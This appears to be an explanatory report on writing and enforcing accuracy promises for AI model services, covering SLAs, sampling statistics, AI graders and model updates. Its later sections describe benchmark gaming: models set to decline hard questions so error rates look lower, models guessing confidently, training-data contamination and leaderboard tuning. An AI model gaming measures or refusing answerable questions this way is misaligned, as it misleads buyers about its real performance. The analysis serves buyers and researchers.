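In its *Gemini Online Inference API on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform Service Level Agreement*, last modified on 30 June 2026, Google Cloud promises that its Gemini models will be available 99.5% of the time each month, which allows about 3.6 hours of downtime in a 30-day month. For some models the figure is 95%, or 36 hours. Google measures downtime by error rate, counting it when more than 5% of valid requests fail for at least five minutes in a row.

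Google defines "Error Rate" as the share of valid requests that return a server failure code. A fluent but false answer counts as a success, so a model that got every question wrong could have an error rate of zero. Google also tolerates some technical failures, and would record no downtime if 4% of requests failed throughout the month.

A customer who loses service gets a credit of 10%, 25% or 50% of that month's bill, depending on how far uptime fell. The customer has to request the credit within 30 days and send log files showing when the failures happened. The credit is the customer's only remedy. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Service Level Agreement* has similar terms for Amazon's model service, with credits of up to 100%, but it excludes outages caused by the underlying software making a model crash repeatedly.

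These promises are modest, but a customer can enforce them easily. Both the customer's computers and Google's record the failure codes, and neither side needs an expert to interpret them.

### Why uptime and copyright but not accuracy

Developers have more control over uptime and copyright infringement than over accuracy, which partly explains the difference in what they promise. Google runs the servers, and a developer chooses its training data and filters. Copyright indemnities also exclude much of what the developer can't control. OpenAI, for example, does not cover a customer who ignored or switched off its citation, filtering or safety features. Accuracy also depends partly on the customer, who may ask a vague question or leave out a document, but a developer could write exceptions for that too. Shared control is a reason to make only a narrow promise about accuracy, but it doesn't fully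 explain why the standard terms make no such promise.

A more serious problem is that many customers can have losses at the same time. Home insurers rely on most houses not burning down at once. But if a developer releases an update that makes its model worse at reading contracts, every customer who uses it for contracts is affected at once. If 10,000 customers each pay $10,000 a month and each lose $200,000, their losses total $2 billion, against monthly revenue of $100 million.

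But downtime also hits many customers at once, and Google handles that by limiting the credit. Paying those 10,000 customers half a month's bill each would cost $50 million, no matter how much they had lost. A developer could offer the same credit for missing an accuracy target. Copyright claims carry no such limit, but a developer may find them easier to bear. Many claims about training data raise the same legal question, so one defence can serve many customers, and the rights holder might well have sued the developer anyway.

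Measurement is probably the biggest difference. Computers detect downtime automatically. A rights holder who thinks a model has copied her work has her own reasons to look for the copy, and she has to prove infringement before the developer owes anyone money. A wrong answer in a private summary produces no failure code and gives no outsider a reason to complain, so the parties would have to set up and pay for detection themselves.

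### What lawyers report from negotiations

Large customers can negotiate their own terms, and some lawyers report that these terms are starting to cover accuracy. In *Negotiating AI Provisions in Commercial and Technology Contracts*, the law firm Morgan Lewis, which advises both buyers and sellers of technology, describes more deals with performance benchmarks, accuracy thresholds and duties to put things right when outputs fall short. It adds that the thresholds are "time intensive to create".

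Morgan Lewis also sees pressure to treat AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, less like software and more like a hired service. Software customers usually pay for access and are responsible for how they use the tool, which the firm considers reasonable when a human makes every important decision. When an agent makes some of those decisions, sophisticated buyers want the contract to describe the agent's work, the decisions it makes and the systems it touches, and to tie warranties and liability to results. Vendors are resisting some of these demands, and the firm describes the shift as slow and mostly confined to critical tasks. OpenAI's standard terms of November 2026 instead make customers responsible for supervising their agents and for what those agents do, including any purchases.

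Morgan Lewis does not say how many deals include such clauses or give an example of a threshold, so its report is better evidence that the clauses exist than that they are common. The report also does not identify the sellers. A company selling an invoice-reading tool built on another developer's model can test the tool on invoices and may be willing to promise a result. If it uses the model under Anthropic's or OpenAI's standard terms, it cannot pass the risk of missing that result back to the developer.

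In July 2026, the Intellectual Property Owners Association, a trade body, published *Customer Contracting Toolkit for B2B AI Services* by Bridge, Costales and colleagues, a set of template clauses for corporate buyers to use as opening positions in negotiations. The clauses include a warranty that outputs will be "materially accurate", a maximum rate of hallucinations (outputs with false, fabricated or unsupported claims) on designated tasks, and a right to stay on one version of a model for 12 months. All three appear in a section called "Possible Future Issues", which suggests that even lawyers drafting for buyers don't yet regard them as standard.

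Bridge and colleagues expect providers to object that accuracy is probabilistic, that the parties may disagree about how to measure it, and that results depend on inputs the provider does not control. They advise the buyer to accept a statistical promise, specify the measurement method in detail, and limit the promise to tasks where measurement is feasible. All three replies are sensible, but most of the difficulty then lies in specifying the method.

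The sample service-level agreement gives a suggested uptime of 99.9%, with a formula and a scale of credits. It leaves the figures for speed, accuracy and hallucination blank. The clause on speed at least defines what to time and where to time it. For accuracy, the agreement refers to a schedule of tasks, test questions and grading methods, but the whole schedule is a placeholder marked "to be drafted".

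Bridge and colleagues also leave the measuring to the provider. The provider would send monthly reports and give the customer reasonable access to the underlying data, which would also be used to settle any dispute. A customer can check uptime figures against its own logs, but it may have nothing to check accuracy figures against. If the provider missed the accuracy target for two measurement periods in a row, the customer could leave and recover the unused part of any prepaid fees, while keeping its right to seek damages.

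### Writing costs and proof costs

Economists who study why contracts have gaps distinguish the cost of writing a term from the cost of proving that somebody broke it. The parties pay the first in every contract and the second only if they end up in a dispute. Let *b* be the value of a term to the two parties together, *w* the cost of writing it, *k* the cost of proving a breach, and *p* the chance that somebody will have to prove one. The term is worth including if

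*b* > *w* + *pk*.

Suppose a term is worth $30,000 and costs $5,000 to write. Proving a breach would cost $200,000, but only one contract in a hundred leads to a dispute. The expected cost is $5,000 + 0.01 × $200,000 = $7,000, so the parties include the term. If writing it cost $40,000, they would leave it out even if proof were free.

In this theory, *p* also falls as the damages for breach rise, because a seller who would owe a large sum has a strong reason to keep the promise. Disputes are then rare, and the expected cost of proof, *pk*, is small. Nothing comparable reduces *w*, the cost of writing the terms. On this view, contracts are incomplete mainly because terms are expensive to write, and the expense of proving a breach matters little.

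Some evidence from AI contracts fits this explanation. Copyright infringement can take years of litigation to prove, and both developers cover it. Accuracy thresholds seem to be appearing first in large negotiated deals, where the term can be valuable enough to justify the drafting, and Morgan Lewis complains specifically about how long they take to create. They also have to be drafted again for every customer, because each has its own mix of tasks, whereas a developer can write one uptime clause for everybody.

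Drafting difficulty cannot be the only reason providers don't warrant accuracy. A warranty that outputs will be "materially accurate" takes one sentence, and providers could let an arbitrator work out what it means. Bridge and colleagues expect providers to resist such a warranty, partly because the measurement may be disputed, which is a cost of proof. Anthropic's standard terms also address accuracy already, in several clauses that put the risk on the customer, so the company did not omit the warranty to save on drafting.

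The theory assumes that the buyer learns of a breach for free. A landlord knows at once that the rent has not arrived. The buyer of a model's answers has to grade a sample of them to find out whether the seller has exceeded the promised error rate, and she has to do so even if the seller has kept its word. It therefore helps to split the cost of proof into *m*, the cost of measuring the error rate, and *l*, the cost of litigating over it. The condition becomes

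*b* > *w* + *m* + *pl*.

The threat of a large payment can still make litigation rare, but it does not remove the need to measure the model's performance. A careful seller cannot reduce *p* to zero either, because a model that meets the target on average will sometimes miss it on an unlucky sample. The liability caps also weaken the threat, since a customer who can recover at most a year's fees may not find it worth hiring an expert to prove the breach.

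How well the theory works should then depend on the task. If a program can grade the output, as with code that must pass agreed tests, *m* is close to zero and the main expense is writing a good schedule. For legal advice, *m* includes an expert's fee for every answer in the sample, and a long contract would need new samples whenever the developer changed the model.

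## How to turn reliability into a number that can be checked

Bridge and colleagues left the measurement schedule of their sample agreement for someone else to write. The schedule must specify what counts as an error and how serious it is, the unit to count, the task distribution, the model version and settings, the measurement period, and how to treat refusals. It must also name the grader, meaning the person, program or AI model that decides whether an output is wrong. If the schedule leaves any of these open, the seller and buyer can calculate different error rates from the same outputs.

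### What an error-rate clause has to fix

Suppose a firm uses a model over a year to extract ten fields, such as the date and the total, from each of 1,000 invoices. The model leaves 500 of the 10,000 fields blank and gets 100 wrong, which looks like an error rate of 1%. The table gives two readings of each term, with invented numbers.

| Term left open | One reading | Another reading |
|---|---|---|
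| Error and severity | Wrong values only (30 fields): 0.3% | Formatting slips too (100 fields): 1% |
| Unit | Wrong fields: 1% | Invoices with a wrong field (60): 6% |
| Task distribution | The 800 typed invoices (20 wrong fields): 0.25% | The 200 scanned invoices (80 wrong fields): 4% |
| Version and settings | Slow, careful setting: 1% | Fast setting: 2.5% |
| Grader | A clerk who makes no mistakes: 1% | A program that also flags 3% of correct fields: 3.8% |
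| Period | Whole year: 1% | Worst month: 6.5% |
| Refusals | Ignore blank fields: 1.05% | Count blank fields as errors: 6% |

The seller could honestly report 0.3% and the buyer 6%. Bridge and colleagues settle a few of these points in the body of their agreement. They count at most one hallucination per output, so a long report with one false claim counts the same as a report with fifty. They set a separate limit on refusals, since a model that declines every hard question will make few errors.

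The mix of tasks can affect error rates as much in practice as it does in the table. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), a law graduate checked every law and precedent that several models mentioned in their exam answers. The models had made up or misquoted 66.9% of the precedents but only 14.8% of the laws, so a buyer's overall error rate would depend heavily on how often its questions call for precedents.

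### A clause for invoices

For a narrow task, one paragraph can cover nearly everything:

> In each calendar month, the model will get no more than 1% of extracted fields wrong. The fields are supplier name, invoice number, date, currency and total. This promise covers typed invoices in English that the customer sends to model version X at the settings in Annex 1. A field is wrong if it differs from the value printed on the invoice once both are in the format in Annex 2. A blank field is wrong if the printed value is legible. Each month a clerk whom both parties accept will draw 1,570 invoices at random, choose one field at random from each, and read it without seeing the model's output. The provider breaches this clause if the model got more than 22 of those fields wrong.

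The clerk checks one field per invoice because errors cluster within invoices. A smudged page may cause errors in all five fields, so the parties would learn little more from checking all five than from checking one. At 20 seconds a field, the checks take about nine hours a month, which is little work for a firm that handles tens of thousands of invoices.

The clause still treats a wrong date and a wrong total alike. The parties could add a stricter limit for totals, say 0.1%, but checking it would require a larger sample.

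### Where the clause breaks on research answers

Suppose the buyer also wants the 1% promise to apply when it asks the model whether to enter the Polish market for heat pumps. That answer can't be compared with a printed value. It can also mislead without saying anything false, for instance by not mentioning that a subsidy is about to end. A definition of error that covers only false statements would miss that omission, while one that covers "material omissions" leaves the parties to argue over what was material.

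The error rate also depends on whether the unit is an answer or a claim. If an answer makes 40 claims and each has an independent 1% chance of being false, then 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%, of such answers contain at least one false claim. Counting claims instead gives a rate of 1%, but someone has to divide the text into claims, and one sentence about a subsidy might count as one claim or four. Adding trivial true claims would also lower the rate.

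The task distribution is hard to write down because the buyer doesn't know what it will want to research next year. Refusals are hard to recognise because a model can hedge ("demand may grow, depending on policy") without declining to answer. The clerk would have to be an expert on the Polish heating market, and another expert might disagree.

The parties can keep some of the clause if they narrow it. The provider could promise that every cited work exists, that quotations match their sources and that sums are correct. A clerk or a program can check all of these, but a report could pass every check and still recommend the wrong market.

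### How many answers somebody has to check

If a model's true error rate is *p*, the chance that *n* randomly chosen answers are all correct is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

To show with 95% confidence that a model's error rate is below *p*, the parties need to find no errors in a sample large enough that a model with error rate *p* would have at most a 5% chance of making none. For a rate of 1%, that takes 299 answers, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 5%. For 0.1% it takes about 3,000, and for 1 in 100,000 about 300,000. The required sample size is roughly 3 divided by *p*.

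These are the smallest possible samples, because they assume that the grader finds no errors. A single error raises the requirement for the 1% limit from 299 answers to 473. The arithmetic also assumes a random sample, so 300 easy questions chosen by the seller would prove very little.

If a lawyer needs 15 minutes to check an answer and charges $200 an hour, each check costs $50. Testing a promised error rate of 1% would then cost about $15,000, a rate of 0.1% about $150,000, and a rate of 0.001% about $15 million. Very low error rates are too expensive to prove, even if a model achieves them, unless a program can do the grading.

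### The seller's risk and the buyer's risk

Because the test uses a sample, the seller risks failing it with a model that meets the promise, and the buyer risks accepting one that doesn't. Statisticians call these the producer's risk and the consumer's risk.

With a small sample, protecting one party exposes the other. If the contract requires all 299 answers to be right, a model with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the promised maximum, would pass only 22% of the time. If the buyer instead has to prove a breach with 95% confidence, the grader would have to find at least seven errors in the 299, and a model with a true error rate of 2%, twice the promised maximum, would still pass 61% of the time.

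A larger sample reduces both risks. The invoice clause allows 22 errors in 1,570 fields. Under that rule, a model with a true error rate of 1% fails about 5% of the time, and one with a true rate of 2% passes about 5% of the time. The clerk would have to check about 3,150 fields to separate 0.5% from 1% equally well. No practical sample can separate 1% from 1.1%, so the contract has to accept a range of error rates in which whether a model passes depends largely on chance.

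Repeated testing adds to the seller's risk. A model with an error rate of exactly 1% that has a 5% chance of failing the test each month has a 46% chance of failing at least once in a year. Bridge and colleagues let the customer leave only after two failures in a row, which cuts the chance that the customer can leave undeservedly to about 3% a year. A model with a 2% error rate would still fail almost every month. However, a serious fault lasting three weeks may have no contractual consequence under this rule.

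### When the grader makes mistakes

So far the grader has been perfect. A real one misses some errors and flags some correct answers. Its sensitivity is the share of wrong answers that it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of correct answers that it flags. The error rate it reports is then

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × false-alarm rate.

Suppose 2% of a model's answers are wrong, and a grader flags 80% of the wrong answers and 3% of the correct ones. The measured error rate is then 0.02 × 0.80 + 0.98 × 0.03 = 4.54%, more than twice the true rate. Nearly two-thirds of the flagged answers are correct.

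Anyone who knows how often the grader errs can reverse the calculation, using a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

true rate = (observed rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-alarm rate).

In this example, the correction gives (4.54% − 3%) ÷ 0.77 = 2%, which is the true error rate. If the parties wrongly assume a false-alarm rate of 4%, the corrected estimate falls to about 0.7%. If they assume 2%, it rises to about 3.3%. Misjudging the grader's false-alarm rate by one percentage point can therefore make the model appear to have kept a 1% promise that it broke.

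People can measure the AI grader's false-alarm rate by grading some of the same answers by hand. Estimating a rate of 3% to within one point either way takes about 1,100 correct answers. But grading 1,100 answers by hand would already give the model's error rate to within about 0.8 points, without the AI grader.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways to spend a fixed budget of human grading. People can grade the model's answers directly, or they can measure an AI grader's mistakes and then let it grade an unlimited number of answers. The AI grader helps most when about half the answers are wrong. When errors are rare, it is worth using only if, roughly, it errs less often than the model it grades. By the paper's formula, a grader that is equally reliable on right and wrong answers must be correct more than 98% of the time for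 a model with a 2% error rate, and more than 99% of the time for one with a 1% error rate.

Lee and colleagues tested seven AI graders on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two replies, and none met the condition. Claude Opus 4.6 came closer than weaker graders. On an easier set of comparisons, even the small GPT-4.1-mini met the condition. The correction still removed most of the bias in the Chatbot Arena results, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the right answer about as often as they should. But the intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, too wide to enforce a promise of 1%.

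*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) turns the correction into a pass-or-fail test. The test limits the buyer's risk, the chance of certifying a bad model, by lowering the pass mark (the highest observed error rate allowed) when the parties know less about the grader. Suppose the promised error rate is 1%, and people have measured the mistakes of the grader above on 980 correct answers and 20 wrong ones. The grader then checks 10,000 new answers. A model with a true error rate of 1% should show an observed rate of 3.8%, and the allowance for uncertainty lowers the pass mark to about 2.8%. A model that never made an error would show about 3%, all of it false alarms, so it would fail more often than not. The uncertainty about the grader is larger than the promised rate. The paper's main illustration uses a limit of 25%, which leaves much more room for this uncertainty.

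*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, also from 2026, compares the 1978 formula with newer estimators that give more precise results from the same hand-graded answers. The newer estimators need hand-graded answers from the model under test, whereas the older formula lets the parties measure the grader's error rates once and reuse them. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, showed that reusing them can give badly wrong results, because a grader may find one model's mistakes easier to spot than another's.

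Fiedler had two AI graders mark exam answers from two small open models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. Subtracting a grader's false-alarm rate from its sensitivity gives a measure of its quality, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. On biology questions, where the graders did worse than in mathematics, one grader scored 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's. When one comparison used a single set of grader measurements to correct both models' results, it ranked the less accurate model higher with high confidence. A contract that allows an AI grader should therefore require new hand-graded answers whenever the provider changes the model.

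### How often AI graders are wrong

*Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) compared grades from OpenAI's GPT-5 mini with human labels on 1,853 answers to questions about popular misconceptions. The two agreed on 95.3% of the answers. GPT-5 mini missed 4 of 873 wrong answers, but it marked 83 of 980 correct ones as wrong, a false-alarm rate of 8.5%. If those rates carried over to a model that erred 1% of the time, the measured error rate would be 9.4%.

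The AI grader in *Beyond Case Law* (2026) was also too strict, so a seller would object to it. It rejected 15% of the legal answers that people considered correct, sometimes because they were accurate but short on detail, and passed about 3% of the wrong ones. Buyers would object to the automatic detector in *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026) because it missed 46.6% of subtler errors about the size of financial figures, compared with 1.1% of blatant errors, although the researchers checked it on only 50 samples.

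Graders also find it harder to notice missing support than a contradiction. *When Citations Mislead?* (2026) tested seven models on claims about court decisions. One of them, GLM-4.7, wrongly accepted 1.18% of the claims the decision contradicted and 9.55% of those it did not mention. A buyer of legal research most needs a grader to catch this kind of invented support.

The wording of the grader's instructions also affects its errors. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) reports that changing the prompt mainly reduced false alarms in the commercial models, by a lot for GPT-5.4 and a little for Claude Opus 4.7. For the small open model Llama-3-8B, missed errors began to outnumber false alarms. If a clause names "an AI grader" without fixing its version and prompt, the parties can dispute the error rate.

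### When experts disagree

Human experts are the usual standard for measuring a grader, but they disagree with each other. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026), physicians who scored the same answers to one set of clinical cases agreed 77% of the time. The best AI grader, a Claude model, agreed with them 82% of the time, so by that measure it was as good as another physician. On a different set of cases, using the same rubric, physicians and Google's Gemini both gave the answers an average score of 74%, while GPT-5 gave 59%. If a contract promised a score of 70%, these answers would meet it with physicians or Gemini as the grader, but not with GPT-5.

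Training and a detailed rubric help graders agree. In *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026), eight trained annotators agreed with GPT-5.4-mini on 95.37% of 3,864 rubric items. The 4.6% disagreement is still more than twice a promised error rate of 2%.

High agreement can also be misleading when errors are rare. If two graders each flagged 1% of answers completely at random, they would agree on 98%. Researchers therefore often report kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, on which 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) found that when nearly all of a model's answers were wrong, raw agreement among physicians was high but chance-corrected agreement was lower. The same problem would arise with a model that is nearly always right.

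Kappa depends heavily on the kind of error. In *Marking the Wrong Symptoms* (2026), a physician and an AI grader reviewed 650 samples of medical text. Their kappa was 0.76 on whether a response contained a confident error but only 0.42 on misapplied medical terms. In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026), medical experts and an AI grader reached a kappa of 0.649 on open-ended answers, after the researchers excluded one expert whose grades were out of line with the others'. Two parties in a dispute would probably find it harder to agree on whose grades to exclude.

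Letting the grader decline to judge can limit the damage. The AI grader in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) searches the web when it is unsure, and passes the case to a person if it remains unsure. The paper sets the grader's threshold so that, with high confidence, its error rate on the cases it does judge stays below a chosen limit. This could save a lot of human grading, but the cases left for people are likely to be the difficult ones. A 5% limit on the grader's error rate is also too loose for checking a promised error rate of 1%.

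Where experts really disagree, the parties can define an error by how many experts reject the answer. For example, they could count an answer as wrong only if two of three named experts independently reject it. This makes the error rate reproducible. But the rule also leaves out many answers that one competent expert would call wrong, so the promised error rate will probably be lower than the buyer's own estimate.

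### When the buyer's work changes

A model can pass the test in January and fail in June because the buyer sends it different work. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) distinguishes data drift, in which the inputs change, from concept drift, in which the right answer to the same input changes.

The invoice example shows data drift. The model got 0.25% of fields wrong on typed invoices and 4% on scanned ones, so the firm's mix of 80% typed and 20% scanned gave an average error rate of 1%. If the firm buys a company that still works on paper, and scans rise to half of the firm's invoices, the average rises to 2.1%. The model is no worse than before, so the seller would reasonably refuse to pay. An example of concept drift is a government changing a tax rule, so that last year's correct advice is now wrong.

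Prosiegel's *Insuring AI* describes the same two changes as the performance risk that the reinsurer Munich Re faces when it covers AI models. An insurer that prices a guarantee from past test results has to assume that future inputs will resemble past ones.

The parties can handle data drift by measuring typed and scanned invoices separately and averaging the results using weights agreed at signing. The provider is then responsible for how well the model handles each type, while the buyer bears the risk that the mix of invoices changes. Each type needs its own sample, so a buyer with ten types of task may pay for ten samples. To handle concept drift, the provider might promise that answers reflect the law as of a stated date, such as 1 January, or supply the model with updated reference documents and accept responsibility for later changes.

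### When the provider changes the model

The provider can also change the model it sells. According to *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), unannounced updates can reduce accuracy, make a model refuse requests it used to accept, or break the output format the customer's software expects. For example, the Chinese developer DeepSeek offered ten documented releases in nineteen months under the same name, deepseek-chat (Abraham and Bucknall, *Silent Updates*, 2026).

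Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, looked for unannounced changes to online model services. Every hour for more than four months, they sent the letter "x" to 189 services and recorded the probabilities each returned for the first token of its reply. They found 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 involved models with published weights, hosted by companies other than the developer, and none involved the 19 OpenAI services they followed.

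This kind of monitoring costs about 14 cents a year for one model, compared with at least $146 for the tested alternatives. It works only if the provider returns probabilities, which 23% of the reachable services on one large marketplace did. It also can't show whether accuracy fell, but a buyer could use it to decide when to take a fresh sample.

Contracts usually deal with model changes through version pinning, in which the provider keeps serving one fixed version. All nine developers in Abraham and Bucknall's survey offer versioned model names, and five have documentation describing versions that customers can pin. None gives outsiders a way to verify which version produced an answer. Six have terms that forbid benchmarking or could plausibly be read that way, so an error-rate clause should give the buyer an express right to test.

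A pinned model can still behave differently if the software around it changes. Anthropic promises in *Model IDs and versioning* not to change the weights or configuration behind a model's name, but warns that changes to its request router, safety classifiers or sampling logic can cause minor differences in behaviour. A larger difference appeared in August 2025, when a fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a different purpose, which made the answers worse. The fault affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour (Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*), a peak that a monthly average would mostly hide.

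A model's settings can matter as much as its version. On 4 March 2026, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort in its coding product, Claude Code, from high to medium. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) lists this as one of three changes behind the complaints. Neither the model's weights nor the service for customers who connect their own software to it had changed. Anthropic later admitted that its internal tests had not at first reproduced the problem. A contract clause that named only the model would not have covered this change, so the clause should also fix the reasoning effort, the standing instructions and any tools the model can use.

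A buyer can pin a model version only until the provider retires it. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model. OpenAI gives at least six months for generally available models, three for specialised variants and sometimes only two weeks for previews, and it may move faster for safety or legal reasons. A buyer who signed a 12-month guarantee for GPT-5 on 1 June 2026 would have learnt ten days later that the model would shut down on 11 December.

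Bridge and colleagues would require the provider to give notice of any change likely to reduce accuracy, and let the customer either stay on the old version or leave without penalty. Staying also has a drawback, since the newer version may well be more accurate. *Test Before You Deploy* suggests that customers run their own tests on each update and adopt it only if it passes. Under the invoice clause, testing each new version would take another nine hours of a clerk's time, but for legal answers at $50 a check, the same 1,570 checks would cost $78,500.

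## How benchmark gaming weakens a performance promise

A provider that has promised a 1% error rate can keep its promise by making the model more accurate or by benchmark gaming, which lowers the measured rate without helping the buyer. A larger payment for breach makes both more attractive. Economists call the general problem Goodhart's law: a measure becomes less reliable once somebody uses it as a target. The buyer sometimes does best to tie less money to the measure, or none.

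### Paying for the part you can measure

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute about paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect whatever the tests left out, such as curiosity and good writing. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that the opponents can be right even if the tests measure basic skills perfectly.

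An AI provider also has two kinds of work. It can improve the model on what the contract measures, such as whether citations exist, and on what nobody grades, such as whether a market report mentions the risk that matters most. Assume it does some of the ungraded work anyway, to protect its reputation. Let *b*₁ be the value to the buyer of one more unit of measured quality, *b*₂ the value of one more unit of unmeasured quality, and *k* the units of unmeasured quality that the provider gives up for each extra unit of measured quality. If the provider doesn't mind risk, the best reward for a unit of measured quality is

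*b*₁ − *kb*₂.

Suppose *b*₁ is $10 and *b*₂ is $8. If the two kinds of work don't compete, *k* is zero and the buyer should pay the full $10. If each extra unit of the first kind reduces the second by half a unit, the best reward falls to $6. If it reduces the second by one and a quarter units, the best reward is zero. A provider that dislikes risk should get an even smaller reward when the measurement is noisy. The formula also covers penalties, because charging a provider for each error has the same effect on its choices as paying it for each error avoided.

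The two kinds of work can also help each other. A provider that removes false statements from its training data may improve both the graded answers and the ungraded ones. Then *k* is negative, and the buyer should pay more than the measured quality alone is worth. Whether a strong guarantee helps or harms the buyer therefore depends largely on how the provider would improve its score.

Holmstrom and Milgrom use the model to explain why homeowners seldom pay builders a bonus for finishing on time, although commercial buyers often do. Commercial buildings are more standardised, so the buyer can check the quality, and a builder who hurries can't easily do worse work unnoticed. In the extreme case, the job is worthless without the unmeasured work, and the builder can freely shift effort between that work and speed. Any bonus for speed then makes the builder abandon the unmeasured work, so a fixed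 price is best. By the same reasoning, a guarantee is safer for invoice fields than for market research, because the measured values in an invoice are nearly everything the buyer wants.

### Declining the hard questions

The easiest way to lower a model's error rate is to have it decline hard questions. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 40 wrong, an error rate of 4%, and 300 hard questions account for 33 of those errors. If the provider sets the model to decline those 300, it makes 7 errors in 700 answers, a rate of 1%, without having become any better at answering. The seller of a customer-service bot could similarly raise its resolution rate by counting a conversation as resolved when the customer gives up.

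Declining to answer can sometimes benefit the buyer. By declining the 300 hard questions, the model avoids 33 wrong answers but withholds 267 right ones, or about eight for every error avoided. That is worthwhile for a hospital checking drug doses, but not for a shop that wants ideas for its newsletter. The contract should specify how often the model may decline, because a provider paid only for a low error rate will decline too often.

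Counting every refusal as an error rewards models for guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A student with a 10% chance of being right expects 0.1 points from guessing and none from writing "I don't know", so guessing is the better choice whenever there is any chance of being right. Of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance and one gave partial credit. A developer that tunes its models to do well on such tests is in effect training them to guess when they don't know the answer.

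"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reports that in May 2025 DeepSeek-V3 was asked for co-author Adam Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. The paper proves that guessing raises a model's expected score on tests that give no credit for "I don't know". It is harder to say how much of the guessing by real models comes from this scoring, since that depends on how heavily developers tune to these tests.

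Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how confident it should be before it answers. If the threshold is *t*, a right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A model with probability *p* of being right then expects

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

points from answering, which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer costs nine points. On the 300 hard questions, where the model is right 89% of the time, it would expect 0.89 − 0.11 × 9 = −0.10 points from each answer, so it should decline. With a threshold of 50%, it would expect 0.89 − 0.11 = 0.78 and should answer.

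Kalai and colleagues note that the ideal penalty would reflect the harm an error does, but they consider this impractical for a public benchmark because harm differs between users. Setting such a penalty is easier in a contract, because there is only one buyer, who may have a fair idea of how much harm a wrong answer does. The scheme still requires a model that can estimate its own chance of being right.

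Without such a scheme, buyers have trouble spotting the guesses. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that 75.3% of the models' wrong answers contained no hedge, such as "probably". Answers with a hedge were wrong 64.0% of the time, but 40.2% of those without one were also wrong, so confident wording gave little assurance. When a question left out information needed to answer it, the models mentioned the gap or stated an assumption in only 5.7% of their answers.

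### Test questions in the training data

A model's training data may include material from the benchmark used to test it, which is known as contamination. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 coding problems from public software projects, each with the fix that a human programmer wrote. A model has to fix each problem without access to the tests that grade its code. OpenAI released this version of the benchmark in August 2024, and developers commonly quoted scores on it.

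OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on that benchmark. OpenAI used GPT-5 to probe three models from different developers, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, over 15 turns for each problem. For some problems, all three could output the human programmer's fix or the exact wording of the task. Claude Opus 4.5 also reproduced a comment from the code word for word.

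Faulty tests increased the advantage a model gained from contamination. Experienced engineers reviewed 138 problems that an older model, o3, did not consistently solve, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. The share is probably lower in the whole set, because OpenAI picked problems that were difficult for o3. One test required a specific function name that the task description never mentioned. A good programmer would fail unless she happened to pick that name, but a model that had seen the original fix might well pass. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible.

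OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, which it describes as having longer and more realistic tasks. It withdrew the recommendation on 8 July 2026, after an audit of 731 tasks found that roughly 30% were broken (Hyrax's *SWE-Bench Pro Is Broken. So Is Your Procurement Logic* (2026)). If a buyer had followed OpenAI's advice in March and written a minimum SWE-Bench Pro score into a one-year contract, the contract would have relied on a discredited measure by July.

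A developer can also tune a model to a test without using the test's own questions. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, measured the effect with data from the voting site Chatbot Arena. They trained three copies of a small model for the same number of steps, with Arena conversations making up zero, 30% or 70% of the training data. They compared the copies with a rival model on ArenaHard, 500 questions drawn from the Arena, and also tested the copies on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects.

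| Share of Arena data | Wins against the rival on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

This experiment is close to the two-task model, because the training budget was fixed and more of one kind of data meant less of another. The ArenaHard win rate more than doubled, while the MMLU score fell slightly. The fall is too small to show that tuning for one test does much damage elsewhere, but the results do show that a large gain on one test can come without any gain on another. Some of this is expected, since the Arena tests conversation and MMLU mostly tests knowledge. Still, a buyer who paid for the higher ArenaHard score could easily have got nothing for the money.

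### Reporting the best of many tries

A provider can raise its reported score without any tuning by testing many versions and publishing the best result. Every score contains some luck, and the highest of several scores usually contains more good luck than the average one.

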